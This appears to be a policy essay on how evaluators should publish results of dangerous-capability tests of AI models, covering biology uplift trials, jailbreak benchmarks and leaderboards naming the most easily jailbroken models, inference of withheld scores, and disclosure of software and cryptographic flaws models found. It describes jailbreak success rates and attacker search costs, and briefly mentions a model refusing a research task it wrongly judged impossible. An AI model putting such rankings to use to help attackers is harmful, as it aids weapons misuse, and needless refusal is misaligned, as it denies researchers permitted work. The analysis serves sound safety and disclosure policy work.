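A trial with people comes closer than a benchmark to measuring uplift. Two recent trials took place in laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with tasks that people could do on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people to write plans for attacks. The developer of the AI model Beam did the same in a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

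| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work with AI and the internet, or the internet alone | 5.2 percent finished the main tasks with AI and 6.6 percent without |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | A common procedure with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, or the internet alone | Better with AI, but too few people to be sure |
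| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer tasks with AI, or the internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans with AI, or a search engine | Clear uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people | Written plans with Beam, or another AI model | No significant difference |

The sample sizes for the pilot and for Zhang and colleagues' study come from a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which also lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to 10 people in each group. That trial's uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

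The Frontier Model Forum's tiers would keep the detailed methods and full threat models of such trials within trusted networks. Hong and colleagues published much more than the tiers would allow. Their paper gives the standard participants had to meet in every task, and they put their analysis plan and code online. Before publication, a board of advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and gave its approval. The Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the board.

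This was reasonable because Hong and colleagues designed a trial that was safe to describe. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the tasks were separate and used harmless materials. The organisers also supplied the equipment and ingredients, so the paper doesn't explain how to get them. Someone who copied the whole experiment would end up with a harmless virus. The Forum's usual reasons for restricting detailed methods therefore hardly applied.

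Only nine of the 153 people finished the three central tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

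A one-line summary saying that AI gave no significant help would have been true, but it would have left out all of this and might have reassured a government that should still be worried. Hong and colleagues had also registered the trial publicly before it began. If they had found a large uplift and not published it, outsiders would have known that a result was missing. Testers who don't register their trials could publish only the reassuring ones, and nobody would notice.

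Gupta and colleagues had more sensitive material to withhold, because their participants wrote plans for mass-casualty attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10 percent of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only plans for radiological attacks, which use radioactive material, met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift.

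The paper doesn't print the plans or name the model. Withholding the plans was clearly right, since experts had graded them and an attacker could learn from the best ones. Withholding the name achieves less, because several of the researchers work on Amazon's Nova models and a reader can make a good guess. But an attacker who guessed the name would have gained little by the time the paper appeared. The model was first tested before its release, and Amazon then changed the model's training and filters to address the radiological problem. In a second test, the uplift was below the threshold.

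An attacker might gain more from the category. The result suggests that AI helps more with radiological attacks than with other kinds, and Amazon's fix did not change other companies' models, so publishing the category is a real attention hazard. But the authorities that guard radioactive material also need to know, as do developers who have concentrated on biology. The category is vague enough that publishing it was probably right. Future trials could describe their scenarios the same way, giving the attacker's budget and level of education but only the broad type of weapon.

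Beam's developer published a result that needed no secrecy but did not support the developer's conclusion. Ten people planned with Beam and 10 with Kimi K3, another AI model. The developer admits that the sample was small and the difference not significant, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this conclusion, because nobody in it worked without AI. If both models had tripled people's ability, the two groups would still have looked alike. Readers could not have spotted this mistake if the developer had published a summary without the comparison, on the grounds that methods should be shared only within trusted networks.

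These trials suggest that withholding only the details that would help an attacker is better than keeping all detailed methods private. Testers can publish who took part, what they compared, how they measured success and how uncertain the result is. They should withhold the participants' plans and conversations with the AI, and any scenario that sets out the steps of an attack.

### New designs

An AI system may also produce something that no publication contains, such as a new poison. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported such an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. According to Chan and colleagues, after a simple change to its goal, a drug-discovery model took only hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and others new. Urbina and his colleagues reported that this had worked but withheld the molecules.

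One objection is that the researchers withheld the wrong part. If the experiment took only hours, someone with similar software could make another list, and the valuable secret was that it could be done. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was greater than the data hazard. The opposite objection is that the experiment was less frightening than it sounded. Somebody would still have to make the molecule, keep it stable and deliver it, and attackers who can do that already have known poisons to choose from.

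Both objections have some force, but neither justifies publishing the list. If the molecules are easy to generate again, defenders who need them can do so or ask for them in private. If most would never work, publishing them has little scientific value. The difficult decision was whether to reveal that the experiment had worked. Without the report, companies with similar software could not have guarded against a misuse they had not considered, but the report also gave everyone else the idea. The added danger was probably modest, because the people best placed to repeat the experiment were already skilled and the report did not help with manufacture.

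There is not yet an equally clear case in biology. Researchers have used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues say that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked when made. They also warn against treating every new design as dangerous. A new genetic sequence may do nothing, and even a working virus would need several other properties to cause a major outbreak.

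Testers should normally check a result before reporting it, but checking a dangerous design could make the result more hazardous. Suppose an AI system lists 10,000 molecules and 100 of them would work as weapons. An attacker who steals the list still has to find those 100, which could take years and might kill him. If the testers have already marked them, he can skip that work. Testers should therefore test no more designs than they need to establish the danger, and use a harmless substitute where possible. In *ABC-Bench*, for example, Liu and colleagues took an AI system's work into the laboratory only for the robot task, where they used a supplier's standard DNA, and left the evasion task on the computer.

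If testers confirm a dangerous design, they can give it to the people who make detectors, treatments or screening software, and tell the public what kind of ability they found. The Paraphrase Project, which used AI-redesigned proteins to test the checks on DNA orders, similarly restricted access to its hazardous data.

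## Results that show which models are easiest to misuse

An attacker who can't obtain a dangerous design may still find a chatbot that will help him create one. Most leading chatbots refuse such requests, so he has to find one that doesn't, or one whose safeguards he can bypass. Evaluators test chatbots for these same weaknesses, and he could use their results instead of searching himself.

How much trouble they save depends on how many weak models there are. If he tries models in random order, the average number he has to try before he finds a weak one is:

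average tries = (models available + 1) ÷ (weak models + 1)

A published ranking helps an attacker most when one model is much weaker than the rest. If two of four models are weak, an attacker who tries them in random order needs 1.7 tries on average to find a weak one, so the ranking saves him less than one try. If only one of eight is weak, he needs 4.5 tries on average, and the ranking saves him 3.5. Failed tries are also risky for him, because a company that notices them can close his account or call the police.

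### What MLCommons published

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 tested eight open-weight models across 11 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Maple and colleagues chose 24 starting prompts for each category, 264 in all. They gave every model each prompt both as written and rewritten with previously described jailbreaks. An automated judge generally marked an answer unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave usable help. The table shows the results for four of the categories, averaged across the eight models.

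| Hazard category | Unsafe answers to plain prompts | Unsafe answers under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violence and weapons, but under attack they did about as badly on those topics as on any other. A regulator who relied on tests with plain requests would be falsely reassured about the worst hazards. Readers can learn this important result without knowing which model gave which answer.

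MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded 39 systems but replaced every name with a label such as "De-Identified System 1", so the grades didn't help anyone choose between them. MLCommons then said it planned public leaderboards with identified results for version 1.0. The new version names its eight models, but only when reporting their overall results.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
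| Results for each model | Overall grade, and change under attack | Scores by hazard category and by type of attack |
| Results for each hazard category | Average across all eight models | Each model's score |
| Attacks | Broad types, with the average result for each | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and which attack went with which prompt |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the thresholds |

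An attacker can therefore see which models are weakest overall, but not which would be most willing to help with a weapon. In the headteacher's test, this would be like publishing System C's unremarkable total but withholding its top score for furniture.

MLCommons keeps the withheld material for auditors and researchers it has authorised, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attacks. MLCommons gave the models' makers 14 days' notice of the test. The makers could have blocked publication only if a model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This is a good rule, because the makers of the weakest models have the most reason to block publication.

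Publishing the average for each type of attack is harder to defend. The most effective type got an unsafe answer about three times as often as the least effective, and nobody can fix the downloaded copies of these models. The attacks all came from existing sources, so a skilled attacker probably learned little, but a beginner now knows which type to read about first. MLCommons could have told developers which types worked best and published only the overall average.

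### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible. They also judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, and not by the harm they would typically expect. For each hazard category, they considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful purpose
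- whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

Apart from lawful purpose, these criteria are much the same as the general ones for estimating the danger that publication adds. The rule about the worst realistic harm stops testers from justifying a release by guessing that an attack is very unlikely. But it doesn't account for the benefits of publishing, and a strict reader could use it to forbid even the pooled score for weapons. How much the rule forbids depends largely on what testers consider realistic.

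Indiscriminate weapons did poorly on these criteria. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a model could make a real difference by supplying specialised knowledge, one of the main things attackers lack. Maple and colleagues expect pooled results to remain the most detailed that MLCommons ever publishes for this category. Even if its measurements become much more accurate, MLCommons doesn't expect to say which model is most helpful to someone building a weapon.

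Child sexual exploitation received just as much scrutiny, because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Here, though, MLCommons expects to name systems in future versions. Child-safety experts advised that scores for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to this kind of abuse. (The law separately limits what test material evaluators can use.)

The difference makes some sense. One successful attack with a weapon could kill thousands of people, while the organisations that fight child abuse deal with many separate crimes and may need to know which models offenders are likely to use. But MLCommons doesn't explain why the scores need to be public, when it could send them to those organisations privately. There are probably more offenders than people planning mass-casualty attacks, and they need less skill, so more of them could act on a public ranking.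 The best argument for publishing is that it would embarrass the makers of the worst models, and the companies that host them, into doing something.

### Why sensitive scores need margins of error

MLCommons requires scores to have margins of error before it names systems by category, as one of its member organisations suggested. A wrong score may lead a child-protection group to spend its time on the wrong model, and may give a developer an undeserved bad reputation. MLCommons can't yet provide these margins, so it withheld each model's scores in all 11 categories, including ones like defamation, where a ranking would be much less dangerous.

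One problem is the number of prompts. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model gives unsafe answers to half of 24 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. With 264 prompts, the margin falls to about 6 points, for a range of 44 to 56 percent.

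The margin for one model in one category is somewhere between the two. Testers who apply 11 attacks to 24 starting prompts get 264 attacked prompts, but these are not 264 independent tests. A model that refuses one version of a question is more likely to refuse the others. The equivalent number of independent prompts is:

264 ÷ (1 + 10r)

where r is the correlation between a model's results on different versions of the same prompt. If r is 0, the versions are unrelated and all 264 count. If r is 1, every version gets the same result and the testers have learned no more than they would from 24 prompts. If r is 0.3, they have the equivalent of 66 prompts and a margin of about 12 points. A model that scored 50 percent could then easily be as safe as one that scored 40.

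The automated judge also makes mistakes, and extra prompts don't fix them. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human markers, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. But in the benchmark, it marked only 18.65 percent of answers under attack as unsafe. Its false alarm rate there must have been lower, because at the original rate it would have marked at least 37.9 percent as unsafe even if every answer were safe. Nobody knows how much lower, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct a model's score.

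Some of the results are also hard to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. They may have detected the attacks or misinterpreted the rewritten questions, and the judge may have misinterpreted their answers. Maple and colleagues discovered after the test that one of the eight models had been used to help write the prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. The researchers were right to publish these problems, which are of no use to an attacker.

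### Working out a withheld score

An average can reveal an individual score to anyone who knows the other scores. Suppose the headteacher's testers publish only the average for furniture, which is 20 out of 25. The makers of Systems A, B and D then announce their own scores of 22, 23 and 11. Any pupil can do the subtraction:

System C = (4 × 20) − (22 + 23 + 11) = 24

Neither the testers nor its maker published System C's score, but people now know that C is the best system for moving furniture.

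A pupil who knows only the scores for A and B can work out that C and D got 35 points between them. Neither can have more than 25, so each must have at least 10.

Testers can also reveal a system's score by updating their results. Suppose they later test System E on the same questions and publish a new average of 21 for the five systems. Readers can subtract the four old systems' total of 80 from the new total of 105 to find that System E got 25 out of 25. The testers could have avoided this by adding several systems at once or by changing the questions.

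Rounding the average also helps hide individual scores. If the testers had rounded it to the nearest whole number, the true average could have been anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5, and System C's score anywhere from 22 to the maximum of 25. The uncertainty grows with the number of systems. With eight systems, rounding to a whole percentage leaves a range of eight points for an individual score, while rounding to two decimal places, as MLCommons does, leaves less than a tenth of a point. MLCommons would lose nothing by dropping the decimals, given how often its judge makes mistakes.

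Readers can infer something about every model from a very low average, even without the individual scores. Eight models each answered 24 plain prompts per category, for a total of 192 answers. The 1.56 percent average for violent crimes therefore means three unsafe answers in total, so no model gave more than three. This is reassuring, but a very high average would let readers infer that every model gave many unsafe answers.

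MLCommons' figures are still fairly safe from this kind of arithmetic. Eight models and 11 categories make 88 scores. Even if readers knew every model's exact total and every category's exact average, they would have only 18 independent facts, far too few to work out the individual scores. But each score that a developer publishes for the same test would make the others easier to work out. An attacker could also download all eight models and try to measure the missing scores himself, but he doesn't have the rewritten prompts, so withholding them helps protect the scores too.

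Evaluators who follow the AAIMES Network's advice to check what readers could infer should include this arithmetic in the check. They should use every score they can find in the developers' own reports and repeat the arithmetic whenever they add a system.

### Evaluators who name the weakest models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes the kind of ranking that MLCommons avoids. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from four companies with 1,500 combinations of jailbreaks. They asked the models for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks, and called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

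Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers estimate that an attacker with their tools would have to spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, it would probably cost more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists.

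These differences are too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 random combinations, the 95 percent range is roughly 50 to 80 for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini. In a check against human markers, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of harmless answers, though it missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI is therefore much closer than MLCommons to having scores accurate enough to publish with model names.

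FAR.AI names models mainly because an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest model within reach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show how it compares with its competitors. FAR.AI wants governments to have a common minimum standard to use when buying AI systems and deciding which models to test most carefully. It also says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other companies already use, so the lowest-ranked companies can improve.

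Customers also have reason to want results published with model names. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose. But a school or hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which model has good safeguards overall, and has little use for a ranking of models by how readily they help with nerve gas.

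Publishing names can also get a response from companies that ignore private warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper emailed the maker of Grok in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. They add that Anthropic opened an unusually transparent channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the US government suspended access to Fable 5, but still imposes strict secrecy on people who report jailbreaks for weapons. They attribute the difference to outside pressure.

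Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI left out details that could help someone use the jailbreaks, and in some charts they numbered the techniques instead of naming them. They sent the full report to the companies before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for a copy.

Timm and colleagues were less careful about timing. The leaderboard appeared on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the final round of tests began, and they don't say whether the two weaker models had been repaired by then. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and helped write the report, proposes a stricter rule in his article with Barton-Cooper, which would let people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed.

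The overall ranking probably did little harm, since two of the four models were weak and an attacker would have found one of them quickly. It also put pressure on two large companies. The leaderboard's breakdown by type of weapon helps an attacker more, because it shows which model to use for each type, and it adds much less pressure. FAR.AI could have published the ranking immediately and withheld the breakdown until the companies had fixed their models or a deadline had passed.

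Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 54 models separate scores for chemical and biological weapons, information that MLCommons expects to keep pooled. Each score is the chance that an attack gets past the model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

That difference matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, after 100 attempts he would have a 76 percent chance of success with the first model and more than 99 percent with the second. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the company might stop him long before the hundredth. Still, a ranking like this is most useful to someone who will make only a few attempts, which probably describes careless beginners better than determined experts.

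Gray Swan has released scores for each model, though it keeps its test questions private. MLCommons shouldn't release its own scores for each model just because Gray Swan has. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the same reasoning when it is used to justify publishing a technique that another group will soon publish.

### A weakness that the developer repaired

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how an evaluator can name a model and describe its weakness without giving attackers much. SecureBio got access to early versions of the model on 26 October 2026. One version had OpenAI's biological filters switched off so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. On the task that measures help with evading the checks on DNA orders, this version refused only 2.1 percent of requests. Earlier OpenAI models, tested the same way, had refused all of them.

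SecureBio told OpenAI about the finding on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without filters now refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published the finding on 2 December.

In versions with the full safeguards, the filters had blocked the requests throughout. The fault was in the backup to those filters, and it would have mattered if an attacker had got past them or if OpenAI had switched them off for a customer it wrongly trusted.

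If SecureBio had published the figure of 2.1 percent on 30 October, attackers would have known what to try when the model came out. By December, they could no longer use the weakness because OpenAI had fixed it before the release. Waiting 33 days did very little harm. Other developers could still learn that a new model may lose a safeguard its predecessors had, and that they should test the model's own refusals separately from the filters. Readers could also see that the outside test had led to a repair.

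Publishing a weakness can be risky even after the developer has repaired it. A developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a test while it still answers similar ones, and attackers can learn from a published finding which similar ones to try. Before describing the weakness in public, an evaluator should therefore check the repair with requests the developer hasn't seen.

### Open-weight models

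None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An attacker will keep the old version if it is more helpful, so an evaluator who waits for a repair may wait indefinitely.

Open-weight models also lack the protections that a company can add when it runs a model on its own servers, such as filtering requests and answers or closing an attacker's account. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can make as many attempts as they like without anyone noticing, and can change how the model produces its answers. Timm and colleagues tested only closed models. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to an interview with Gleave, FAR.AI also tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models off the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a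 fair standard for them, and plans to add them later.

FAR.AI's and MLCommons' policies therefore conflict less than they seem to. FAR.AI named closed models, which their makers could fix, while MLCommons tested only open-weight models and pooled the most sensitive scores.

Gleave's experience suggests that MLCommons' caution matters little for experts. If an expert can break any open-weight model in a few hours, a ranking of safeguards saves him only those hours, and he will care more about what the model can do once broken. But a beginner may not know how to break a model at all, and would benefit from knowing which one will help him without much persuasion. The score is also permanent, so it remains useful to beginners until a more capable model with equally poor safeguards is released.

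An expert may find a result about ability more useful than one about safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, named GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of its tests, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Companies and governments need that estimate to judge how long they have to prepare before attackers can freely download an ability that now exists only in closed models. AISI could have published the estimate without naming the model, but the name lets other researchers check it, and an attacker could have made a good guess at the model from ordinary programming benchmarks, so the decision to name it seems reasonable.

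Even results for a whole group of models can help attackers decide what kind of model to look for. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in a new set of safety tests. Most attackers could have guessed this, though, and governments need the evidence to decide how to regulate open-weight models.

When a benchmark measures how easily models can be misused for weapons, evaluators should leave open-weight models' individual scores out of public reports and send them to the developers, hosting companies and governments that can still act on them. Developers can improve their next model. Companies that run the model for customers can add their own filters, which won't stop someone running their own copy but will stop people who don't have the equipment to run one. Governments can judge how urgently to prepare.

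Running the tests before the model's release would be better still. OpenAI needed a week to correct the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. The maker of an open-weight model could also correct such a fault, but only if it hears about it before putting the files online.

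## Software flaws and broken cryptography found during testing

The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra affected a model that the public couldn't use yet, but a test of hacking or mathematical ability can reveal a fault in something that millions of people already use. Most benchmarks have an answer key before anyone runs a model, so the testers know what they have to protect. But if they ask a model to find flaws in real software or a better attack on a real cipher, a correct answer may be one that nobody has seen before.

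A software flaw or cryptographic break found during testing is most dangerous before anyone has repaired the affected systems. Afterwards, the finding mainly helps defenders avoid repeating the mistake. Testers therefore have to decide when to publish and whom to tell first.

Testers don't have to wait to publish the score. A report that a model found 12 unknown flaws, three of them serious, shows a government how capable the model is without showing attackers where the flaws are, as long as the testers leave out the names of the 12 programs.

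### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have a routine for such findings, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the people who can repair the flaw before telling the public. It usually works like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw on their own equipment and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and works out which versions have it. If several products share the faulty code, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the US can contact the other makers.
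4. The maker writes and tests a repair.
5. The maker releases the repair with a short notice about how urgent it is.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often after giving users time to install the repair.

The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's makers 90 days. If they release a fix in time, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days, because users need the warning sooner.

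The deadline pressures the maker to finish the repair. The extra 30 days are useful because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old version.

Finders also can't wait too long, because someone else may find the same flaw. If the chance of that is p each month, then over n months:

chance that someone else finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance each month | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
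|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 46 percent |
| 20 percent | 49 percent | 93 percent |

AI probably raises the chance that someone else will find the flaw in any given month, since other people may soon have a model as good as the one that found it. This is a reason for shorter disclosure deadlines. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a security community that already struggles to check and repair all the flaws that models find, so makers may need more time for repairs when delay is most dangerous.

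### When word leaks before the repair

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers were working to fix two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

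A leak like this reverses the order of coordinated disclosure, because attackers learn which program to search before site owners have a fix to install. Until then, owners can only restrict their sites or hope they aren't attacked. In this case the damage seems to have been limited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but not on a mass scale. Testers and software makers should still agree in advance how to respond to a leak, including whether they would release an incomplete fix or a temporary workaround.

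### The attack on HAWK

Flaws in cryptography can be harder to repair than flaws in a program, because the mistake may be in mathematics that many programs share. In July 2026, Anthropic published the full details of such a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for checking who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

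Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this type of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have had to double its key size to restore the security they had claimed, and small keys were part of its appeal.

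Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method with demonstration code and coordinated an announcement on the public mailing list of NIST, which runs the competition for the standard. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Anthropic was right to publish everything, because no one was using HAWK, so an attacker had nothing to break into. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have adopted a weak standard. Publishing the code also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack like this one is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

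Other results are much harder to check. Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Anthropic published this attack too, along with the prompts and a record of the model's reasoning. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Someone could try the same prompts on other ciphers, but they probably gave attackers little help because they were mostly encouragement.

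Anthropic ended its article by asking how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. Less than five months later, it had to make a similar decision about cryptography that was in use.

### The December statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

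| | HAWK, July | Joint statement, December |
|---|---|---|
| In use | No | Yes |
| Told before the public | The designers, the US government and industry partners | The US government |
| Published | The full method and demonstration code | That the weaknesses exist, are mathematical, and don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards |
| Withheld | Nothing needed to repeat the attack | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |
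| What defenders could do | Drop HAWK | Replace the affected cryptography, which may take years |

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also moved up the deadline for their own switch to post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, to the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods was justified, since an attacker could have used them long before most organisations had replaced the affected cryptography.

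But outsiders can't check the reassurance as they could check the attack on HAWK. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and risk losing access to further information if they speak. However, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

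### What readers worked out

The public first heard officially about the findings on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA didn't say which algorithms were weak, but it listed some that operators should look for in their systems and others they could use temporarily if they couldn't yet move to the new standards.

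In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the two lists the same day. He concluded that a widely used group of elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and check identities, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA, an older method, might be safe for now. He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because AI companies had reported it and the NSA mentioned no progress on quantum computers. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin reached a similar conclusion about the curves in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed that conclusion about the curves.

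The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this clue. Telling operators only to replace everything would not have revealed which algorithm was weak, but operators who can't replace everything at once need to know what is safe in the meantime. Any useful answer separates the strong algorithms from the weak ones, so readers can identify the weak one by elimination, as with the furniture scores.

A clue about which algorithm is weak can save an attacker money. Suppose that 10 algorithms are in wide use, one of them has a weakness, and searching each one with an AI model costs $100,000, as the HAWK attack did. An attacker who searches them in random order will need 5.5 searches on average, costing $550,000. Knowing which one to search saves an average of $450,000.

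A government could easily afford either sum, but it might not pay for the search unless it thought there was something to find. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES because it thought the task was impossible. Since December, people searching for weaknesses in current cryptography have had good reason to think there are some.

After Valsorda published his guess, keeping the algorithms' names secret probably confused ordinary administrators more than it hindered skilled attackers, who could also read his blog. Attackers would still have learned from official confirmation that the money was worth spending. When the NSA issued its advice, the companies and the government could reasonably have named the algorithms and kept only the methods secret.

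### What the announcement set off

Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that he had been briefed and that people should not ignore the warning. When asked what was affected, he told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

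The alarm about RSA may have been unfounded. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a version that protects websites and online banking. Faisal also reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

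Some of the confusion was easier to avoid. On 30 November, Anthropic had published unrelated papers about a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Many people confused the two discoveries and could have concluded that the NSA was telling them to switch to broken standards. The companies' joint statement explained the difference, but it came three days after the NSA's warning.

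Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting would have been right if the secret had been kept, but rumours had been spreading for about ten days by then. It would have been better to publish the warning, the list of unaffected standards and the distinction from Anthropic's papers together on 2 December, since none of these would have given an attacker a method.

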